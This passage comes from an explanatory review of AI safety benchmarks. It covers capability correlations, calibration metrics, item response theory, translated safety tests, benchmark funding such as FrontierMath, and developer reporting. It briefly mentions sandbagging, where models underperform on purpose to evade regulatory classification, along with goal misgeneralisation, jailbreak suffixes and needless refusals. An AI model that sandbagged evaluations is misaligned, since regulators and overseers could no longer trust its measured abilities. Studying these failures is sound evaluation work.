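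| WMDP | Knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The more capable models knew more about ethics but were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Correlations with training compute, which the team could estimate for 21 of the models, were often similar. For MT-Bench, the correlation was 79.8 per cent.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 per cent. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like two more tests of general ability. The comparison is rough, because a correlation depends on how varied the test-takers are as well as on the tests. Suppose a safety test correlates at 0.80 with ability among models of every size. In a narrower group of models whose ability varies half as much, the correlation falls to about 0.55 if the variation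 in safety scores that ability doesn't explain stays the same. Someone comparing only this year's leading models would probably see weaker correlations than Ren and colleagues did.

The 40 per cent line is also imprecise. With 26 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 40 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0 to 69 per cent. The sample is easily large enough to distinguish ETHICS from sycophancy, but not Discrim-Eval (33.2 per cent) from AdvGLUE++ (45.8 per cent), a test of altered sentences.

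WMDP has the strongest correlations in the table, and they are negative because models score higher on it the less they know. Ren and colleagues say such a test is not prone to safetywashing, since a company cannot raise its score simply by training a larger model. But WMDP scores correlate with ability as strongly as ETHICS scores do, in the opposite direction, and a model that knows very little would do well on WMDP. Desai and colleagues ignore the sign of the correlation when they ask whether a benchmark measures something distinct.

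### Two formulas for knowing one's limits

A well-calibrated model is right on about 70 per cent of the questions for which it claims 70 per cent confidence. How closely a calibration score tracks accuracy can depend heavily on the metric. Ren and colleagues compared two metrics on MMLU and found that root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of 20.1 per cent with accuracy, compared with 95.5 per cent for the Brier score.

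In a simplified form, the Brier score has two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\left[(p_c - c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\left[p_c(1-p_c)\right]}_{\text{uncertainty left over}}$$

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Suppose one model always claims 90 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time, while another always claims 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Lower Brier scores are better, so on that measure the more accurate model appears better calibrated.

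The Brier score is a reasonable choice for comparing calibration methods on a single model, because the model's accuracy hardly changes from one method to another. It is misleading for comparing different models. An evaluator who used it that way may simply have reused a familiar formula.

### When ability makes a model safer

A safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with general capability, because competence prevents some kinds of harm. A chatbot that knows more pharmacology should recommend fewer fatal doses, and a good test of medical safety should reflect that. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but they object to companies taking credit for safety work when those companies only trained a better model.

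The correlation also does not show what causes it. A developer with a large budget can afford both more training and more safety staff, so its models could do well on both kinds of test even if greater ability did not improve safety. The correlation with computing power has the same weakness, since computing power costs money.

A low correlation is no recommendation either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero. Noise can also hide a real connection:

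$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in safety scores that does not come from chance. The formula treats the capabilities score as free of noise. If a test's true correlation with ability is 80 per cent but three quarters of its variation is noise, the observed correlation is only 40 per cent. CrowS-Pairs, which has an observed correlation of 28.5 per cent, is one of the bias tests in which Blodgett and colleagues found many faulty sentence pairs. Those faults may partly explain why it appears independent of capability.

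Ren and colleagues also propose defining AI safety research as a set of goals that are "empirically separable" from general advances in capability. Nine of the paper's 12 authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, which has a similar rule among the guiding principles on its *Research Projects* page. The organisation does not pursue research that makes models safer by making them more capable.

This is a sensible rule for deciding what to fund, because if companies will make models more capable anyway, a problem that disappears with scale does not need research funding. But the rule reflects a judgement about how to spend effort, which a hospital choosing a chatbot has no reason to share. If one model gives half as many dangerous answers as another, patients benefit whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues could reply that a larger model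 may also know more about weapons, so total risk can rise while some safety scores improve. That is a good argument against equating capability with safety, but the hospital's patients would still get fewer dangerous answers.

### The theory that the correlations cannot test

*Safetywashing* concludes that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research on machine-learning safety. Ren and colleagues use "alignment theory" to mean reasoning from the large dangers of advanced AI down to problems that researchers can study now. Their main evidence is that plausible arguments predict correlations badly. For example, one could argue that resistance to trick inputs is separate from intelligence, because optical illusions fool intelligent people, or that it is part of intelligence, because a superintelligence would not fall for simple tricks.

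The data fit both arguments. Scores on ANLI, a set of language problems that the leading models of the time got wrong, had an 81.5 per cent correlation with capability. Resistance to GCG, which automatically generates text that gets round a model's safeguards, had a correlation of −28.4 per cent. Nobody could have predicted from the verbal arguments which test would correlate with capability and which would not. Ren and colleagues think ANLI may have measured something distinct in earlier models, so its makers were not necessarily careless.

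A theorist could answer that the theory predicts some of the other results. One of theorists' central worries is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Such a system could get full marks on ETHICS, because ability is enough to work out what people consider right. On this view, a correlation of 82.2 per cent is consistent with the theory and is a reason to doubt that ETHICS measures alignment.

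The results for behaviour also give the theory some support. Capable models scored well on moral knowledge but worse on sycophancy and the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. Ren and colleagues note this difference between knowledge and behaviour, and reasonably warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring them. But alignment theorists had already distinguished a system's capability from its "aimability", or how readily people can direct it towards a goal.

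Correlations among existing chatbots also cannot establish what more advanced systems would do, and people have to imagine a danger before they can write a benchmark for it. Ren and colleagues allow for this kind of speculation and mention work on corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction. Their criticism is strongest against long chains of reasoning that end in a confident claim about how neural networks behave today.

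### Newer models, similar overlap

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) still found a general factor, which accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten popular capability benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues come closer to repeating the whole of Ren and colleagues' study. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that had formatting problems or barely separated the models, and grouped the rest by subject. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with each other. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked capability tests more closely than they tracked other tests of their own subject. The findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

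Correlations between safety benchmarks on the same subject were often close to zero or negative for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. Desai and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things. The same explanation could apply to the low agreement that Li and colleagues reported among tests of AI agents.

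In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact matching of a written answer, or grading by a model judge) predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject. The rankings from a multiple-choice refusal test were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests graded by a model judge. Likewise, a benchmark's results for gender bias were closer to its own results for racial bias than to another benchmark's results for gender bias. A developer who runs several safety tests with the same kind of judge may therefore have fewer independent pieces of evidence than tests.

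### Giving each question its own difficulty

These correlations mostly use one total per benchmark. Item response theory, which exam boards use for tests such as the GRE, works with individual questions. The usual version gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

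When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, it has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, *a*, determines how fast that chance changes as ability moves above or below the difficulty. If *a* is 1, a model one unit below the difficulty succeeds 27 per cent of the time and a model one unit above succeeds 73 per cent. If *a* is 3, the figures are 5 and 95 per cent, so a single answer to a question with the higher discrimination is much stronger evidence of which model is better.

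A program estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. On a safety test, a "correct" answer is usually a safe one, and θ stands for safety rather than skill.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, allows a model to have several abilities and a question to depend on each to a different degree. Ai2 applied it to 100 models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. The analysis used no information about which benchmarks were about safety, yet it repeatedly produced the same two dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety.

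| Benchmark | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject (harmful requests) | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | −0.21 |

Ai2 lists the safety correlations with the opposite signs. The direction of a hidden dimension is arbitrary, and the table reverses it so that positive numbers correspond to refusing harmful requests.

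The analysis also found that some individual benchmarks mix questions that measure different things. HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less closely related to the safety dimension than its phishing questions were. WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts include 250 harmless ones that test whether a model refuses too much, and these were more closely related to general reasoning.

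Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI data often don't match the conditions of human testing, for which statisticians developed the standard methods. An exam board may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions, whereas Ai2 had 340 times as many questions as models. Many models are also closely related, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 unrelated people sitting an exam. Ai2's models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

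### One safety dimension, or three?

The number of dimensions an analysis finds depends partly on which tests it includes. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used eight safety benchmarks and no general reasoning tests. A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77 per cent. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The first two were almost unrelated.

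Most of Ai2's ten safety benchmarks give models harmful requests, so "refusal" might be a better name for its second dimension than "safety". Spearman's g similarly depends on the choice of tests. A program can find that scores on several benchmarks are correlated, but people have to decide what to call the factor they share.

Averaging across these dimensions can conceal large differences. Suppose a strict model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests but answers only 60 per cent of harmless ones, while a lenient model refuses 60 per cent of the harmful requests and answers 95 per cent of the harmless ones. Both average 77.5 per cent, but choosing between them requires a view about whether it is worse to answer a harmful request or to refuse a harmless one. Rivera and colleagues found that models with high scores on HarmBench tended to have low scores on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of needless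 refusals. Desai and colleagues also found that models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other.

Item response theory can also make testing much cheaper. For several benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to recover nearly the full ranking of models when a program chose each question based on the previous answers. According to Rivera and colleagues' summary of their work, this cuts the cost by 97 to 99 per cent. Running costs are then a weaker excuse for leaving a subject out of a safety suite, although somebody still has to write and check the questions. Ai2 warns that a developer could use the same technique to identify the most revealing safety questions and remove them, leaving a test that an unsafe model would pass.

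### A bias test that rewards careful reading

*BBQ* (2021) introduced a multiple-choice test of social bias in which some questions leave out the information needed to answer them. In an example from Desai and colleagues, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered, and a model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype. Other questions include the needed information, to test whether a stereotype can override plain evidence.

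A model can also answer "John" because of poor reading comprehension. Suppose model A recognises 95 per cent of the unanswerable questions and gives the stereotyped answer to the rest. Model B recognises only 70 per cent, but picks either person equally often on the rest. A is more accurate, although all of its mistakes follow the stereotype and only half of B's do. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more commonly report accuracy, which is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

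Scores on the bias benchmark BBQ appear to depend heavily on reading and reasoning. In Ai2's analysis, they had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. In an older study by Ren and colleagues, the correlation with capability was 76.8 per cent for questions that contain the answer and −37.3 per cent for ambiguous ones, a difference that a single figure for both halves of the test would conceal.

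Accuracy still has some bearing on harm. In the example, A gives a stereotyped answer to 5 per cent of the unanswerable questions and B to 15 per cent, so users would meet the stereotype three times as often with B. Which model is more biased depends on whether "bias" means a model's leanings or its effect on people. BBQ was designed to find out when a model's biases affect its answers, and unanswerable questions were a reasonable way to do that. The dependence on reading seems to be a side effect of the format, not a sign that BBQ's designers confused fairness with intelligence.

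DecodingTrust-Fair, a bias test, has a model predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 based on their race, gender, age and education, and penalises differences between groups. A model that reflects real inequality more accurately may produce larger differences and get a worse score. Someone deciding who gets a loan should not use such a prediction, but an economist studying incomes might need it.

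### What changes in translation

Most safety benchmarks start out in English, and translation is the cheapest way to test other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used item response theory to separate the reasons why a model might fail a translated test. Truong and Koyejo, of Stanford University, were the senior authors. The team put the 315 prompts of a benchmark called MultiJail, each in ten languages, to models from five companies and collected 1.9 million replies. It described the chance of a safe reply like this:

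$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

In the first bracket, θ is the model's general safety and δ adjusts it for the language. In the second, β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is any further difficulty of that prompt in that language. Discrimination, α, works as before. A raw failure rate combines all of these into one number.

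Of the 61 model configurations, 22 failed most often in English, although earlier research had led the team to expect more failures in languages with little training data. Grok, for instance, gave unsafe replies to 22.0 per cent of the English prompts and 12.3 per cent of the Bengali ones. The team found that a failure to understand the prompt explained only about 2 per cent of Grok's replies. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as the team had expected.

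The 22 configurations are not independent, because the team ran each model at four settings for how random its replies are. The 16 Grok configurations come from four models, and the four DeepSeek ones come from one. On a second benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations also did worst in English, this time including eight from GPT. The reversal does not seem specific to Grok or to MultiJail, though nobody has explained it yet.

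Bad translation accounted for only about 1 per cent of the overall variation in τ. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares the drawbacks of safety alignment across six languages, also found that translation quality varied far too little to explain the differences. But translation mattered a lot for some individual prompts. MultiJail's translators had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and drugging a drink into stealing one. Such prompts appeared unusually hard to answer safely, even though explaining how to warm up a car isn't dangerous. Native speakers found noticeable faults in 11 per cent of the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations they checked.

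Even a good translation can change a test. Native speakers looked at 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these 12 mentioned American racial slurs or social security numbers, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. The sample is small, and the speakers knew they were looking for an explanation.

These calculations also use English as the baseline. When the team tried other languages as the baseline, the lists of the 100 prompts with the largest τ had only about 55 prompts in common, on average, between any two baselines. The list of prompts that are "harder in translation" therefore partly reflects which prompts are easier in English.

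*Lost in Translation* (2026) explains that scores on two versions of a test can be compared only if both versions measure the same thing, a requirement psychologists call measurement invariance. Bias tests have particular trouble meeting it because stereotypes differ between countries. If a question relies on an American stereotype that few Koreans have heard of, a model answering in Korean may choose each of the two people in the question equally often and look fair, although it might repeat a Korean stereotype that the test never mentions. *KoBBQ*, which presents a Korean version of BBQ, reports that many of the original items did not work in Korean as written.

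*BBQ* warns that it was designed for English speakers in the United States and that a good score is not evidence of fairness in another culture. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) therefore combines new questions about Bangladeshi society with others adapted from earlier tests. An existing Bengali version was unsuitable because it focused on India. This approach gives a better picture of how a model treats people in Bangladesh, but developers can no longer compare the Bengali and English scores to tell in which language the model is fairer.

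## Evidence on who makes, funds, advertises and uses benchmarks

The makers of BanglaBBQ explained in print why the existing Bengali test did not suit them. Many benchmark makers explain less, and some researchers have begun to interview them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports hour-long video interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks on subjects including bias, toxicity and mental health. Four of the developers worked in industry and one at a university.

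### Tests their own makers do not use

The five hoped that safety benchmarks would measure progress and let people compare companies, but several did not know whether anyone used their own. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it. He had meant to keep improving it but saw little reason to without feedback. Freiesleben and Zezulka urge benchmark makers to stay in close touch with their users, but this is difficult when makers cannot find out who their users are.

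The industry developers did not use published benchmarks for their own safety work. They relied on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and on user logs and feedback. Companies can adapt such tests as users' behaviour changes, but outsiders rarely see them. One developer thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", since a bad score has no clear consequences.

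Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumes AI companies will soon train on any prompt he publishes, so he gives each dataset an estimated expiry date. The others had no plans to update theirs, mostly because the work is expensive and earns them little. Three of the five said they expected ideas of safety to change over time and from place to place, so an outdated benchmark is poor evidence that its maker thinks those ideas are fixed.

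Benchmark developers also differed over what it means when raters disagree. The developer of a mental-health benchmark found that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. He treated this as a problem to solve, with training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Another developer, who works on pluralism, pointed out that people in different parts of the world have different stereotypes in mind. She wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of opinions.

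Suppose ten raters split six to four over whether a reply is harmful. The first developer would have them discuss it, while the second would record the split. Discussion can correct a misreading of the guidelines, but it can also lead all the raters to adopt the same debatable rule, and the agreement figure rises either way. Recording the split avoids this problem, though a company must still decide whether its chatbot may send the reply. The first developer found the discussion sessions "extremely hard to organize", so saving money does not explain his choice. He evidently cared about agreement, or expected reviewers to.

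Li, Tang and colleagues found the five developers they interviewed through their own contacts and social media, and people like to appear competent in interviews. Four of the five did not update their benchmarks, but even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere between 28 and 99 per cent. The interviews show that some developers hold these views, but not how many.

### What companies choose to advertise

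*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that critics should examine what people use benchmarks for, as well as the data and metrics. AI companies use benchmarks partly to advertise. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2 per cent appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5 per cent in only one release. Two companies' announcements may therefore have few tests in common.

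Some companies probably pick the tests on which they look best. But the study also covers models that produce images, audio or video, and a developer without a video model has no use for a video benchmark. In 36 cases, a company tested its own model on a benchmark it had wholly or partly made, and its rivals may not have wanted to promote that benchmark.

To find the most popular benchmarks, the team combined the number of developers with the number of releases:

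$$\text{popularity} = \sqrt{\text{developers} \times \text{releases}}$$

A benchmark that one company mentions in 20 releases scores about 4.5, while one that five companies mention in ten releases in total scores about 7.1. A simple count of releases would have put the first ahead and given companies with many models more influence. AIME 2025, the American mathematics competition, ranked first and appeared in 46.8 per cent of the announcements analysed, followed by GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

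Companies also decide how to label a test. LiveCodeBench's paper describes it as a test of programming, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". GPQA's makers wrote their questions for research on how people could supervise an AI whose answers even experts find hard to check. A company that quotes its GPQA score to impress customers is using the test for a different purpose, so the reason a test was made is a poor guide to why a company advertises its score.

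Of the benchmarks' authors, 43.9 per cent worked in industry and 39.0 per cent in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3 and 33.0 per cent, and among those that Western companies advertised, industry's share reached 64.5 per cent. Baack and colleagues conclude that independent benchmarks are losing ground. They may be right, but the percentages are based on about 2,400 individual authors, so a project with hundreds of authors, such as Humanity's Last Exam, can outweigh dozens of smaller ones. The sample also includes older benchmarks only if companies still mentioned them in 2025, which makes them an unreliable baseline for a trend.

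### General knowledge, mostly of science

Baack and colleagues looked more closely at five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and say that these mostly cover science, technology and mathematics. This is clearly true of two of them. GPQA Diamond covers only chemistry, physics and biology, and about 82 per cent of Humanity's Last Exam is mathematics, science, medicine, computing or engineering. In MMLU, the share is only 33 per cent. When the team pooled the questions from all five tests, science and mathematics made up 30.4 per cent, engineering and technology 11.6 per cent, and the humanities and social sciences 18.8 per cent. Pooling gives more weight to tests with more questions, regardless of their popularity, and GPQA, the most popular of the five, covers only science.

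Convenience explains part of this. Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year, with answers that a program can check, whereas a person has to grade history essays. But convenience does not explain why makers describe the results so broadly. The papers that introduced MMLU-Pro and MMMU, a test that combines text with images, state the aim of tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence. They borrow a scheme that defines "Expert AGI" as performing at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. Baack and colleagues point out that the scheme does not specify who counts as a skilled adult or how many tasks are enough.

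The evidence is weaker for Humanity's Last Exam. The team reads the word "last" as implying that general AI is inevitable, and notes that the makers first considered calling the benchmark "Humanity's Last Stand". The makers also cautioned that a high score would not by itself indicate general intelligence. The team counts this caution as a sign of the same outlook because it echoes that outlook's language. If both the name and the caution support the interpretation, it is hard to see what could have counted against it.

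Baack and colleagues also say that criticism does little to reduce a benchmark's popularity, noting that more than 60 per cent of mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse reported errors in July 2025. But nearly half the year remained at that point, and new benchmarks usually gain users in their first year, so the exam might have spread even faster without the criticism.

None of the 231 benchmarks tests for social bias or resistance to prompt injection. This indicates that companies don't expect such results to attract customers. They may still have run these tests, because the study left out model cards, the technical documents in which developers usually report safety results.

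### Why a bad score counts for more than a good one

People who choose models for a living seem only partly persuaded by the companies' announcements. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks or decided against them for *More than Marketing?* (2024). Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. A higher score could be enough for the researchers, one of whom said the aim in academia was to "just push the number higher". Those in products and policy usually wanted further evidence before a model was released to the public.

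They treated low scores as more informative than high ones, which makes sense if a benchmark covers only the basics. Suppose 20 per cent of candidate models are suitable for a job. A suitable model passes the benchmark 95 per cent of the time, and an unsuitable one passes half the time. Then

$$P(\text{suitable} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

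Even if the model passes, it is still more likely to be unsuitable than suitable, while a fail reduces its chance of being suitable to about 2 per cent. An employer can therefore reasonably reject a model that fails without accepting every model that passes.

The interviewees' accounts differed, perhaps because their workplaces did. One said a very poor result could be a "hammer blow" that ended a project, while another had never seen anyone base a decision about launching a product on a benchmark.

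Several interviewees had built private tests. One who worked on safety features said that his company's policy defined what was safe, so he could not use a public benchmark with different rules to check whether a model complied. Another kept his company's test data secret so that no developer could train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. A venture capitalist who said that "public benchmarking has become like propaganda" had stopped using public scores to choose companies.

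One researcher said students avoid building datasets because conferences often reject papers that offer a new dataset without a new method, so a doctoral student gets little in return for the work. Many benchmark papers are accepted, however, and Bean and colleagues found 445 of them at leading conferences. Still, if careful work on test questions earns little credit, it is less surprising that benchmarks rely on whatever data are easy to get, and that reliance need not reflect anyone's view of what matters.

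Hardy and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks, and most of the interviewees were men. Few interviewees had rejected benchmarks altogether. The interviews date from September 2024, before most current uses of AI agents, but the gap between a general test and a particular job does not depend on the generation of model.

### What developers leave to outsiders

The interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2026), by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, come closer to explaining why some tests disappear. The team examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It looked for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. A report got 0 for a subject it did not mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for enough detail to understand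 the evaluation.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. How the team collected papers probably widened this gap. They found outside papers by searching for each subject, so a paper that ignored bias would not have turned up in the search for bias. Suppose five of 100 outside groups study carbon emissions in full detail and the rest ignore them. The five papers would average 3, but all 100 groups would average 0.15. The scores measure how fully people described an evaluation, not how good it was.

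The average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Different developers released models in the two periods, but there were also declines between successive models from the same developer. Developers had reported this information before, so technical difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why they stopped. One of the ten model developers interviewed said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies did not want to look bad.

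According to the team, bias reporting also declined, although the average recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter studied. An interviewee from a company said that, given the political climate, bias was "something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulator. This is unusually direct evidence of motive because the practice reflects badly on the company, but it is only one person's account.

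Other gaps have more mundane explanations. Only 8 per cent of developers' release reports mentioned the labour of labelling data and moderating content, and outsiders hardly covered it either. Interviewees said that this labour is hard to measure, and that outsiders cannot study it unless the developer reveals whom it employed. They also said that companies test heavily for toxic language because it threatens their reputation and is easier to define. The reports alone do not show how much each reason mattered.

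### Who paid for FrontierMath

Benchmarks of expert ability are expensive, and the companies most able to pay for them are often those whose models will be tested. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. In December it disclosed that OpenAI had supported the work, just before OpenAI presented its o3 model and a record score on the benchmark. Epoch AI did not explain the terms of that support until January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

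OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except that Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 problems and would withhold those solutions from OpenAI. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written consent. OpenAI's competitors therefore had no right to the same access.

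Epoch AI could not publicly reveal OpenAI's role without the company's permission, which it requested before the November announcement and received in December. The agreement allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many did not know. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI conceded in a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that openness with contributors should have been a condition of the deal. He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, a promise that The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes as a safeguard.

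An outsider cannot check a verbal promise, and a developer could benefit from the problems without training on them, for example by studying which ones its model fails. An OpenAI researcher publicly denied that the company had used the problems to guide o3's development. The 50 withheld solutions offer a partial check, because a much better score on the other 250 problems would be reason to suspect that a model had an unfair advantage. But a model with a true success rate of 25 per cent on both sets could easily score 13 points higher on one of them by chance, so the check would reveal only a large advantage.

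Nothing in Epoch AI's account indicates that OpenAI asked for problems that suited its models. Epoch AI says it saw a need for harder mathematics problems and approached several possible funders, and the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. But OpenAI also supplied technical expertise, which Epoch AI does not describe. The deal gave OpenAI better access than its rivals. Finding out whether it also changed the test would require drafts or correspondence from the time.

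Funders can also openly influence which subjects benchmarks cover. In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety, with support from Schmidt Sciences, launched a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new benchmarks in four categories, according to the *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*. Existing benchmarks were not eligible, so the organisers evidently wanted to encourage new work. The categories are good evidence of the organisers' priorities but weaker evidence of the entrants', since a researcher might choose a category for the chance to win $50,000.

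### A shared culture of AI safety

Influence can work through friendships and careers as well as contracts. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that grew out of longtermism, the study of threats to human survival, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They argue that the community's members share values and ways of producing knowledge, and spread them through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Large donations helped the community grow, including grants from a fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it went bankrupt.

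Such a community could affect which benchmarks get made, since someone who worries most about losing control of advanced AI will probably want a test of deception or power-seeking before a test of loan decisions. GPQA fits this pattern because its makers wanted to prepare for AI systems that outperform the experts supervising them. But companies with no particular interest in that problem now use the same test, and a person can study supervision without belonging to any movement. Ahmed and colleagues describe how a community sustains itself, but to show that it changes benchmark design, researchers would need to compare its members' tests with other people's tests of the same property.

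When a reader posted the paper's abstract on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, it drew three comments, which were about readability and formatting and didn't dispute the argument. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a journalist's article in Transformer, says that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's "baggage" by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths too. On that view, separate institutions can make it easier to study a neglected danger, but their members may hear fewer objections from people who think it is exaggerated.

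### Benchmarks in European law

When regulators use benchmarks, a score can affect a company's legal duties. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) list where the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but stress that the views are their own. Benchmarks help classify models by systemic risk and, under Article 15, help show that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure. Other articles give the Act's advisory bodies and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trial schemes, a role in developing benchmarks.

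Much of this therefore depends on tests that somebody still has to write. The timetable has also changed since Eriksson and colleagues compiled their list. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Benchmark makers now have more time, but the people who develop or choose the tests will still have to decide which errors to count and how to weigh them. Companies that take part in sandboxes may have a say in those decisions.

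The law can also reverse a company's incentive to score well. High scores on tests of ability are useful in advertising, and Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC. But if a high score helps classify a model as a systemic risk, its developer may prefer a lower one. Researchers have shown that developers can make models underperform on purpose, a practice called sandbagging. A regulator that uses a popular public benchmark should therefore not assume that companies will try as hard on it as they do for their announcements.

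Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and identified nine kinds of problem with benchmarks. They deliberately selected work that criticises benchmarks, so the review lists what can go wrong but cannot show how often it does. They recommend holding benchmarks to the same standards of transparency and fairness as the AI systems being tested.

### Does the employer predict the test?

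Developers' affiliations do not seem to strongly determine what they evaluate. Reuel and colleagues found only modest differences between types of developer in how much detail the reports released with new models gave on social impacts. Academic developers averaged 0.77 out of 3, companies and non-profits both averaged 0.56, and governments averaged 0.36. Individual companies differed much more, with Google averaging 1.30 and Mistral 0.32.

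Environmental costs were an exception, as academic and non-profit developers reported them in more detail than companies did. Companies may have more to hide, but they may also have trouble getting the figures, since some firms that rent out computing power will not reveal where their data centres are. What developers report about their models is only indirect evidence of how they design benchmarks. The categories also overlap. About 8 per cent of the benchmark authors in Baack and colleagues' sample had more than one affiliation, and a third of those combined a company with another employer or worked for two companies.

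A more direct test would compare a company's results on its own benchmark with its results on independent tests of the same skill. Suppose company A's model beats company B's by six points on A's programming test but by only two points on tests that neither company made. A may have chosen questions its model could answer, or it may care about a certain kind of programming and have both trained its model and designed its test for that kind. In the second case, the benchmark would reflect A's values without any attempt to cheat, but B's customers would still have reason to distrust the ranking.

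Companies do not always defend the benchmarks they create. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified and later published the evidence against it, though by then it had less to gain from the benchmark because the leading models had nearly equal scores.

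## Case studies of how test design shapes claims about alignment

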